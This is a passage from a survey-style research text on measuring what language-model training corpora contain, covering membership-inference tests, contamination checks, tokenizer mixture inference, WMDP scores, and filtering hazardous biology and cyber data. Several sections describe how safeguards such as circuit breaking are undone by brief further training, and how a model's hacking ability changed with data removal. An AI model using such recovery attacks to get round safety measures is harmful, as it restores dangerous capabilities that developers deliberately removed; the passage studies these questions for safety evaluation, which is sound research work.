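These figures were too favorable because of how Shi and colleagues chose the documents. To be sure that some were outside the corpus, they used 394 Wikipedia articles about events, all created after the start of 2023, when the models already existed. To represent the corpus, they used 394 articles from before 2017. An article about a recent event contains names and facts that are new to the model, so its words have low probabilities whether or not any of the older articles were in the corpus. Researchers use the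 same effect to check the cutoff dates of historical models. A test that only estimated an article's age would have done well here, and *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) notes that later analyses found such cues were enough to separate the two groups.

Reducing the difference in dates removes most of the tests' apparent accuracy. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) used a harder benchmark that pairs versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after a cutoff. On Qwen2-7B, four tests based on token probabilities had AUCs between 0.445 and 0.506, and Min-K% Prob scored 0.454, slightly worse than guessing.

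Yin and colleagues' own method reached an AUC of 0.606, which means that, given one document from the training corpus and one from outside it, the method picks the training document about three times in five. It trains the model further, rewarding it for completing the opening of a candidate document with the document's actual ending. Documents from the original corpus should become easier to reconstruct than others. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

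The same method had an AUC of 0.924 on scientific papers from Olmo 3's corpus, but the comparison papers were newer, so dates may have helped again. One of the older tests had an AUC of 0.374, which means that papers in the corpus tended to look less familiar than the comparison papers. Being in the corpus should not have that effect, so the two groups probably differ in some other way that affects the scores.

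### Detecting a dataset by its order

Comparing a text with a rearranged copy of itself avoids the problem of dates. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to check whether a corpus contained a particular test set, such as a thousand questions for evaluating models. The test set is published as a file with the questions in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. A model trained without that file should not give the published order a higher probability than any other. If a model does favor the published order, it probably learned it from the file.

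In the basic version, the researcher shuffles the questions many times and calculates

p = (shuffled copies with a higher probability than the original + 1) / (shuffled copies + 1)

If none of 100 shuffled copies has a higher log probability than the original, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Smaller p-values would take far more shuffling, so Oren and colleagues split the test set into 50 blocks and shuffled each block 51 times. For each block, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. If the published order is arbitrary, the researcher can choose the false positive rate in advance, which Min-K% Prob does not allow.

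The researchers validated the detection test by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They inserted each of ten test sets into the training data between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set with at least 10 copies and sometimes detected one with only two. It found little sign of test sets in the corpora of four public models.

The guarantee applies to a very narrow question. The test would miss questions that entered the corpus one at a time or in a different order. A smaller p doesn't mean more copies, because p also depends on the test set's length and the model's size. The method also seems hard to adapt to beliefs, since people who share an opinion don't write it down in a fixed sequence.

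### Texts planted at known counts

The Hubble models provide a fair test of detection at different levels of repetition. Wei and colleagues collected passages from books, made-up biographies, exam questions and other short texts, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the corpus. They first removed documents that already contained these texts, so the counts should be accurate. The texts assigned zero copies differ from the rest only by chance, so they are a sound comparison group.

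The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the highest AUC among four tests, including Min-K% Prob.

| Copies in the corpus | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So there is no sharp minimum number of copies below which a text leaves no trace. A single copy barely affects the scores, 16 copies make a text fairly easy to detect, and 64 make detection nearly certain. Even the small effect of a single copy can be distinguished from chance across many texts. With 1,000 exam questions in each group, an AUC of 0.58 would be about six standard errors above chance. In the models with a smaller corpus of 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three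 sets of exam questions. A researcher with a good comparison group could therefore detect that a large batch of documents had been in the corpus, but not whether any particular document had been.

These counts don't carry over directly to other models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace when the corpus was larger, and they conclude that detectability depends on frequency relative to corpus size. If it depended only on relative frequency, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to 1,920 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The real number could be lower for a large model, since the 8-billion-parameter models retained more than the 1-billion-parameter models from the same number of copies.

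Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Texts planted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread over all of training. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a text was absent, since the model may have trained on it early and lost the trace later.

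The minimum number of copies needed for detection also depends on the measurement, because probabilities are more sensitive than recovered text. For Wikipedia passages in one of the models, the loss showed a clear effect at 4 copies, but the model began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16.

A model can learn repeated content even when the wording never repeats. Wei and colleagues trained other models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high counts, the larger of these models was better at giving a person's details from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. A test for exact wording could easily miss an opinion that thousands of people have expressed in their own words.

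### From documents to a share

Turning such tests into an estimate of prevalence takes several more steps, and weak tests make each of them difficult. With an AUC of about 0.61, a test might flag 57.5 percent of the documents that were in the corpus and 42.5 percent of those that were not. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 candidate documents, of which 20 percent were in the corpus. The test flags 45.5 percent of them. The correction for imperfect classifiers recovers the true share:

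(0.455 + 0.575 − 1) / (0.575 + 0.575 − 1) = 0.20

Chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, which is tolerable. Uncertainty about the test's error rates is a bigger problem. If the test really flagged 43.5 percent of outside documents instead of 42.5, the estimate would be 25 percent, five points lower.

To measure a detection test's error rates, a researcher needs documents that resemble the candidates but were certainly not in the corpus. In an experiment, the researcher can get them by choosing at random which documents to insert. When the corpus is secret, an outsider can usually be sure that a document was absent only if it was written after the corpus was collected, so the two groups again differ in date.

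Shi and colleagues took 100 excerpts from each of 100 copyrighted books and tested whether they were in GPT-3's corpus. For nearly 90 percent of the books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts. But they had chosen the threshold by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorized with 50 books first published in 2023, so the rate of false alarms on older books outside the corpus is unknown. Flagging 60 percent of a book's excerpts therefore doesn't mean that the corpus contained 60 percent of the book.

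Even an accurate estimate would give the share of candidate documents that are in the corpus, not the share of the corpus that they make up. Suppose a public crawl contains 20,000 pages about women engineers and 80,000 about men, and detection tests show that the developer kept 50 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second. The corpus would then contain 10,000 pages about women and 20,000 about men, so 33 percent of these pages would be about women, compared with 20 percent in the crawl. This calculation assumes that the corpus had no other source of such pages and that the developer repeated both groups equally often. Calculating their share of all documents would also require the size of the corpus.

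### Sampling from an empty prompt

A base model can generate text from an empty prompt, starting only from the marker that separates documents in training. Since a new document follows each marker in the corpus, the model learns how documents begin. An ideal model sampled at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff would produce each kind of document as often as it occurs in the effective training distribution. A researcher could sample 10,000 texts, classify them, and estimate a belief's prevalence from the share that express it. The main advantage is that nobody has to choose a prompt, whose wording could favor some genres over others.

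The result is a share of documents, which can differ greatly from a share of tokens. If a corpus contains 900 posts of 200 tokens and 100 reports of 5,400 tokens, the reports are 10 percent of the documents but 75 percent of the tokens. The researcher can correct for this by weighting each sampled text by its length, provided the model ends its documents in the right places.

Measuring rare content this way takes many samples. For something found in one document in a million, estimating its share with a standard error of a tenth of the true value would take 100 million samples. Models also tend to give rare sequences too little probability, so the estimate would probably be too low even with unlimited samples.

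Running the same classifier on text sampled from Olmo 3 and on documents from its public training mix could check the method, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Early attempts were informal and looked at the single most likely text instead of a random sample. In 2024, given an empty prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question, Microsoft's Phi-3 produced a programming question with a chatbot-style answer, and Mistral's base model produced a travel article about Tulsa, Oklahoma. Google's Gemma only repeated its start marker.

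The arithmetic question was a useful clue that Llama 3's corpus contained text resembling tests or instructions. But the most likely text isn't necessarily typical of a corpus. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely series of 20 tosses is 20 heads, but a typical series has about eight tails. Similarly, a rigid format such as a multiple-choice question can produce the most likely text without being the most common kind of document.

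### Instruction text in base models

Many recent base models were trained on instruction data in mid-training, which complicates any attempt to use them to measure what is on the web. In Olmo 3, the instruction data from mid-training make up only about 0.1 percent of all training tokens. If 5 percent of the texts sampled from an empty prompt looked like instructions, a researcher who took that figure literally would overstate their share of the training data fiftyfold. An error in this direction is likely, because in the Hubble results, texts near the end of training left the strongest traces.

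Removing the instruction-like samples and classifying the rest would help, but it might not be enough, because mid-training could also have changed how the model writes about engineers or politics in ordinary prose. It also isn't always clear which samples to remove. The most likely text from a 2024 version of OLMo was a programming question. Its developers had added instruction data late in training, but the question also resembled ordinary web text, such as posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

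A corpus may contain instruction-like text even if a sample from the model shows none. JetMoE, a small open model, produced ordinary program code when sampled in 2024, although its developers described a late training stage that included such text.

### Recovered text

Researchers sometimes assume that a passage a model produces with high confidence is copied from its corpus. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, tested this assumption with Pythia 6.9B, whose corpus, the Pile, is searchable. They prompted the model with extracts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects, then searched the Pile for exact matches to six-token windows of the output in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9.

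| Subject | High-probability windows | Windows found in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% |
| All four | 4,701 | 41% |

Most of these confident passages therefore matched nothing in the corpus. The true match rate is uncertain. Some prompts came from pages in the Pile, and about a fifth of the windows repeated part of a prompt, which raises the measured rate. But the search tool tokenized text differently from Pythia, so it may have missed some real matches.

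This result means we can't treat confident output as recovered text, but it isn't evidence against free sampling. A good model of a corpus should produce new sentences in the right proportions instead of copying old ones. New human writing also contains many sequences that never occur in the Pile.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a stricter way of tracing output to a corpus. The method finds every stretch of the output that occurs word for word in the corpus. It then estimates how rare each stretch is by multiplying the overall frequencies of its tokens, and keeps only the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of output. This removes common phrases that match thousands of documents by chance. The method still requires an index of the corpus, so it can't confirm the source of text from a model whose corpus is secret.

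For commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model has memorized a known passage. The researcher picks the words in the passage that are hardest to predict and checks whether the model can supply them. If it can, that is good evidence of memorization. But passages recovered this way are not a representative sample of the corpus, because models reproduce duplicated passages far more often than their number of copies would suggest.

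### Source proportions from tokenizers

A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, can contain precise information about the text its developer used to build it. Nearly all developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with individual bytes (roughly letters) and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the text. It merges this pair into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary is large enough. The finished tokenizer includes the ordered list of merges, which records the most common pair at every step.

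Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this record to estimate the proportions of languages, program code and broad sources. Suppose a tokenizer's text contained only English and code, with a share a of English. In samples of equal size, pair A occurs 30 times in English and 10 times in code, while pair B occurs 12 times in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged A before B, then

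30a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 12a + 40(1 − a)

which means that a is at least 62.5 percent. A later merge might put a pair with counts of 9 and 21 before one with counts of 15 and 5, which limits a to at most 72.7 percent. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Because the sample counts never match the original text exactly, some of the inequalities conflict, so Hayase and colleagues let the solution violate them and minimize the total violation.

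The researchers validated the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves, using 100 random mixtures for each setting. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for ten languages. For five English-language sources (websites, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guesses. Accuracy fell sharply when the samples differed in style from the tokenizer's text. For example, using Wikipedia to represent web pages in ten languages raised the typical error to about 1.7 points, which would still be accurate enough for most purposes.

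Hayase and colleagues applied the method to commercial tokenizers and inferred that 63 percent of the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39 percent of the text for GPT-4o's was not in English. These figures are far more precise than a detection test could provide, but they describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's corpus. For the first Llama model, the researchers inferred that the tokenizer's text was 23.1 percent books and 11.3 percent English web pages, while Meta had reported a training mix with 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web text.

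Some developers also reuse another organization's tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, and early OLMo models used one built from the Pile. Analyzing the OLMo tokenizer would therefore reveal the makeup of the Pile, not of Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. Newer tokenizers may be secret too, as Anthropic's was from Claude 3 onwards.

The method is also unlikely to work for measuring beliefs in a corpus. It relies on differences in how often short strings of letters appear, and merges normally stay within a single word. These frequencies differ greatly between English and Arabic, but a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about taxes probably share almost all their common letter pairs.

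### Asking a chatbot for a distribution

When a developer releases only a tuned model, sampling its answers no longer gives the proportions that the base model learned. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the change to the people who rate answers during post-training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, as measured by its probability in a base model. If several answers are equally good and raters prefer typical ones, tuning sharpens the base model's distribution:

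tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model. If γ were 3, for example, a 70 to 30 split would become 93 to 7. This sharpening has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so in principle a researcher who knew γ could reverse it. But post-training also changed the share of women by different amounts in different occupations, which sharpening alone can't explain.

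*The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models, supports part of this account. Where intermediate versions were available, models moved most towards a single answer during tuning on example answers, and this shift favored answers the base model already preferred. A chatbot's usual answer may therefore be a fair guide to the base model's favorite, but not to how often the base model chose it. There is no standard correction for this difference in frequency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can leave a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

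Zhang and colleagues' solution, which they call verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers together with their probabilities. They compared the results with corpus proportions for one question, which asked for the name of a US state. Asked directly, a model answered "California" 95 percent of the time. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet give a probability for each state and averaged ten such lists. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these averages and the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public corpus, was only 0.12. If the errors were of similar size for all states, the averaged probabilities would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

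That is a good result, but RedPajama isn't Claude's corpus, and state names are an easy case. Populous states presumably appear more often in text, so a model that answered based on population might also have done well.

A broader test used eight models and 40 questions, each with at least 20 valid answers. This time Zhang and colleagues counted the answers and ignored the stated probabilities. The average divergence from RedPajama was 14.4 when models gave one answer at a time, 4.3 when they gave a plain list, and 3.5 when they gave a list with probabilities. Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities made little difference to how many valid answers a model listed. A divergence of 3.5 is far larger than the 0.12 for the states, so we can't trust the method to recover corpus proportions in general.

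*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) also shows that tuned models are better at stating a distribution than at sampling from it. When told to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, GPT-4o chose the first in all 200 attempts, although it could write out the distribution correctly. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the share of probability assigned to the wrong answers. Over five such tasks, three base models had average errors of about 0.2, while their tuned versions had errors of 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo 2, the error rose with every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

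Further training on trillions of tokens of code and other text that contained no instructions did not increase the error in Qwen2.5. This is reassuring for base models with a long mid-training stage, but it doesn't show how a small amount of instruction text would affect the error.

Prompting can't fully correct the sampling. Arabi and colleagues tested a tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best method without further training removed only 19 percent of the error. Larger models did no better without such training. The researchers gave the models a distribution to follow, so these experiments measure the ability to sample, not knowledge of a corpus.

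Models state proportions less accurately when nobody gives them the distribution. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how the US public had answered 100 survey questions, and the distributions it stated had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for simulating individual respondents. Huang and colleagues also found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when they simulated people, although models specially trained to imitate human behavior tended to be more accurate when simulating people.

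Surveys are the wrong reference for measuring a corpus. A chatbot's answer about the share of women among engineers may reproduce a census figure, even if its corpus describes engineers as men far more often than the census would suggest. Researchers could test this with OLMo 7B, because women's share of most occupations is lower in its training corpus, Dolma, than in the US workforce. They could ask the model's tuned versions for these shares and check whether the answers match Dolma or the workforce.

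## Hazardous knowledge: what test scores say about the data

Keyword searches are a poor way to find hazardous knowledge in a corpus, so researchers often test the model instead. The best-known test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 four-choice questions. The version now in use has 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry and the rest cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

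The WMDP questions avoid truly dangerous information, because publishing it would help attackers. They cover expert knowledge between textbook science and instructions for a weapon. Some concern precursor research that a weapons developer would have to master first. Others concern neighboring topics, or single components of an attack that would be useless alone. A WMDP score therefore measures what the model learned about subjects close to the hazardous ones, and the researcher has to infer from it whether the corpus contains the hazardous material itself.

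The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way to run the chemistry questions. The model sees no worked examples, and the software picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Base models can take such a test because it doesn't require them to follow instructions. Guessing scores 25 percent. If a model knew some answers for certain and guessed the rest,

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

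An accuracy of 53 percent would then mean that the model had the knowledge to answer 37 percent of the questions. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. They consider a low score more informative, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need.

### The same model with and without the text

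In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much such scores depend on the training text. They trained several base models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were deduplicated web pages, and the last 50 billion were a mid-training mix with more academic papers and instruction data. The models differed in whether and how strictly the researchers had filtered out text related to biological threats.

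The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed. The rest, 8.42 percent of the web pages and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents, went to a small classifier, which removed only those it classified as being about the sensitive subjects. Even with both stages applied throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

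The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. The "weak" filter treated web pages the same way but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. The filtered models' training data repeated a little text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

Most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless, so these percentages don't measure the prevalence of biothreat text. The list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medical writing. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier with a stricter standard of evidence, it removed only 0.94 percent of the web pages.

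The table shows accuracy on the biology questions and on four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense.

| Filter | All questions | Without 405 easily guessed questions | Answers scored one at a time | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong | 40% | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak | 41% | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

Because the researchers chose what to remove, they could attribute the fall in the biology scores to the missing text. The general scores show that filtering had not simply produced worse models. Chance differences between training runs are also an unlikely explanation, because all four filtered models for which O'Brien and colleagues published scores were well below the unfiltered model on the biology questions. Scores on one of the general tests did vary, however, between 47 and 54 percent across the models.

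An outsider who sees only one score can't make that comparison. The model with the weak filter answered 41 percent of all the questions correctly, so by the formula above it could answer 22 percent without guessing. Someone who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the model's corpus covered the subject fairly well.

### Correct answers without the relevant text

Much of that 41 percent may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four answer options but not the question, the models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 if they had been guessing. The researchers set these questions aside, but by subtraction, the three models must still have been right on 27 to 34 percent of the remaining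 868 without seeing the questions. The filtered models' scores of 34 and 35 percent on that set are therefore weak evidence that they had learned anything about the subject.

However, the 405 questions may test knowledge as well as guessing. Filtering lowered accuracy on them from 73 percent to 49 or 57 percent, a larger drop than on the other questions. Someone who knows biology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question, and a model may do the same.

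Scoring the answers one at a time makes shortcuts harder. The software puts each answer after the question in a separate prompt and compares the average log probability per token, so the model never sees the options together. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that don't work in this format, leaving 1,076 and a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Both filtered models scored within that margin of chance. On the multiple-choice test with the easily guessed questions removed, they had kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. If that half had come from leftover knowledge, they should have scored about 31 percent in this format.

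This format is also closer to ordinary text continuation. It seems the better choice for measuring a corpus, though it is less sensitive. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing.

Scores can rise after training on false information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite sensitive biology papers to be full of errors, expecting the rewritten papers to make the filtered models even less accurate. Training on them often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting patterns in the answers. A corpus full of pseudoscience could presumably have the same effect.

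They also checked the opposite problem, that the filtered models might have scored badly because the filter had removed exam-like documents. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items about other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little or none of the difference.

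Comparisons between models from different developers are much harder to interpret. OLMo 2 7B scored 43 percent when answers were scored one at a time, 7 points above the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. OLMo 2's developers used the same web collection and a mid-training mix with a smaller share of scientific text. The scores therefore rank the two mixes in the wrong order, probably because OLMo 2 trained on far more text in total. A model's recall of hazardous information, like its recall of other facts, depends on how often the information appeared in its training, not on the share of the corpus that contains it.

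Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test format. Google's Gemma 3 4B matched the unfiltered model when answers were scored separately, but beat it by 9 points on multiple choice after easily guessed questions were removed.

A model may also work out an answer from harmless science. WMDP is open to this because its questions concern subjects close to ordinary biology and chemistry. This seems to have helped the small models in *Deep Ignorance* little, since the filtered ones scored no better than guessing when they couldn't compare options. A much larger model that writes out its reasoning could do better, and its score would then be weaker evidence of whether the corpus contained the answers.

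### Absence and suppression

A model may score low because the training data lacks the relevant text, because the model is too weak to have learned from it, or because the questions are badly worded. Post-training or instructions may also prevent a model from using what it learned.

*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) provides a simple example of such suppression. GPT-4 scored 69 percent on the WMDP chemistry questions. When the researchers placed it in a system with instructions to answer at random whenever a question might involve anything dangerous, it scored 43 percent, although its training data had not changed. If it guessed equally often on easy and hard questions, random answers to about 59 percent of the questions would explain the whole drop.

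Instructions are easy to remove, but some methods change the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains a model to produce scrambled hidden states on dangerous subjects. It lowered the unfiltered model's score on the multiple-choice questions more than filtering the corpus did. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that this model's corpus contained less about biological threats than the filtered one, although it had not been filtered.

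Further training on harmless text can show whether a model's hazardous knowledge is missing or only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. These articles could not teach a model the answers, so any large improvement had to come from information it already contained. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking quickly came back.

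Training on related text is a harder test, because it can teach a model new facts as well as revive old ones. How fast the score rises helps distinguish the two, since a model can recover suppressed knowledge with little training but needs more to learn something new. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, including papers used to write WMDP's questions. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, roughly 0.06 percent of the amount used in the original training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods. This fits the explanation that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since models learn rare facts slowly.

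In another test, the researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could understand the subject and had lacked only the facts. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract.

| Test | Text filtered out | Knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking |
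|---|---|---|
| Answer supplied in the prompt | High score | Low score |
| Further training on unrelated articles | No change | Rapid recovery |
| Further training on related papers | Slow improvement | Much faster recovery |

A weak model might also show no change after training on unrelated articles, so the tests work best together. If a model does well on general tests and can use an answer given in its prompt, but scores no better than guessing without that answer and doesn't improve after training on unrelated articles, the most likely explanation is that its training data lacked the relevant text. Researchers can run all of these tests on a model whose training data is secret, as long as the model's parameters are public.

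Low test scores after an attack still can't prove that the text was absent from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a different attack might recover more than theirs did. The information may also have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, or only early in training and then been forgotten, like the planted texts that left no trace in the finished Hubble models.

### Other filters

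The same reasoning works less well for behavior than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After further training on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly less likely than the unfiltered one to comply with harmful requests. It was much more likely to comply when the prompt included examples of compliance.

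The results from the two filtered models suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. A model's readiness to write insults may therefore be weak evidence of how many insults its corpus contained. This is still a hypothesis, because the two models differed in size and developer. Tice and colleagues' experiment partly supports it, since removing most text about AI reduced their base model's misaligned choices but did not eliminate them.

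Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked the result. Test scores can't fill that gap. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives these results for four models with public parameters:

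| Model | Biology questions | Chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 86% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 86% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 83% | 66% |
| Code World Model | 78% | 65% |

Meta and OpenAI may have filtered more biology than their models' scores suggest. They may have removed only material more dangerous than anything in WMDP, and the scores include the questions that models can often answer from the options alone. The two models built for programming did worst in chemistry, perhaps because their training text contained less of it, but they may equally have lost some of their chemistry during later training on code. Without an unfiltered version of each model, nobody can tell how much of a score is due to the data. Refusals had little effect, as gpt-oss-120b declined fewer than 2 percent of the questions and the other models declined none.

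### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a similar comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as post-training increased. The company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct solutions. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept general programming tasks.

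The company then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working attack. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent. The older K3 succeeded on 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

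The removal had a larger effect than the difference of 9.5 points suggests. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and a score near 100 has little room to show a change. But the margin of error for the difference depends on the number of tasks. It would be nearly 10 points with 100 tasks and about 3 points with 1,000.

Even without the security material, the released model gained almost 48 points over K3, or 83 percent of the gain made by the version that kept it. General programming skill was apparently enough for most of the tasks, partly because the model receives the source code and a hint. In this respect the test resembles the questions that O'Brien and colleagues asked with the abstract supplied, on which their filtered models also did well. WMDP mostly tests recall, while Moonshot's test also measures what a model can work out from the material it is given. A high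 score on a test like Moonshot's is therefore much weaker evidence that the corpus contained text about hacking.

Moonshot's comparison also can't isolate the effect of removing documents, because the company removed reinforcement-learning tasks at the same time and did not publish a separate score for each change. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from ordinary web pages. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release a model that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that aim did not require removing the knowledge completely.

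The older K3 shows that a low score can mislead. In a test by British and American government institutes, published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's training data may have lacked text about hacking. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, which would contain few examples of advanced attacks because Anthropic blocks requests for help with them.

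This explanation is possible, but K3.1 Pro makes it less convincing. The new model's score on Moonshot's test rose from 33 to 81 percent after much more post-training, even though the company had removed security material. K3's weakness may therefore have come more from limited training on long programming tasks than from missing text. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

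Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro's parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so other researchers can look for suppressed knowledge. They could train the model briefly on programming text unrelated to security and see whether its hacking score rises towards 90 percent. They could also ask factual questions about security without supplying source code, which would better measure what the filter removed.

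## Filtering the data while keeping a way to measure it

Moonshot could measure how filtering affected Kimi K3.1 Pro because it had also trained a version with the security material. Anyone with only the released model can't make that comparison. A base model imitates its effective training distribution, so readings from it describe, at best, the text the developer kept rather than all the text it collected. As developers filter more thoroughly, probing their models provides less information about what is on the web.

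Suppose a developer collects a million documents, of which 1,000, or 0.1 percent, are hazardous. A filter removes 90 percent of the hazardous documents and 5 percent of the others. That leaves 100 hazardous documents among 949,150, or about 0.0105 percent. The hazardous share estimated by probing a model trained on the filtered documents would be almost ten times too low for the original collection, even if the model reproduced its training text perfectly.

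Someone who knows the filter's error rates can undo this:

odds before filtering = odds after filtering × (share of harmless documents kept / share of hazardous documents kept)

Here the factor is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, and the result is again 0.1 percent. But if the filter had really caught 99 percent of the hazardous documents instead of 90, the same 0.0105 percent would imply an original share of 1 percent, and nobody could tell these two cases apart from the model alone. The amount of harmless text wrongly removed matters much less. If the filter had removed 10 percent of it instead of 5, the estimate would fall only to 0.095 percent.

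The correction becomes less reliable as filters improve. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98 percent of the documents it should, and that 44 percent of its flags are correct. The correction multiplies the odds by about 50 if the classifier catches 98 percent, but by only about 33 if it catches 97 percent. Distinguishing between those two rates would require a large test set.

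### Effects on text that filters do not target

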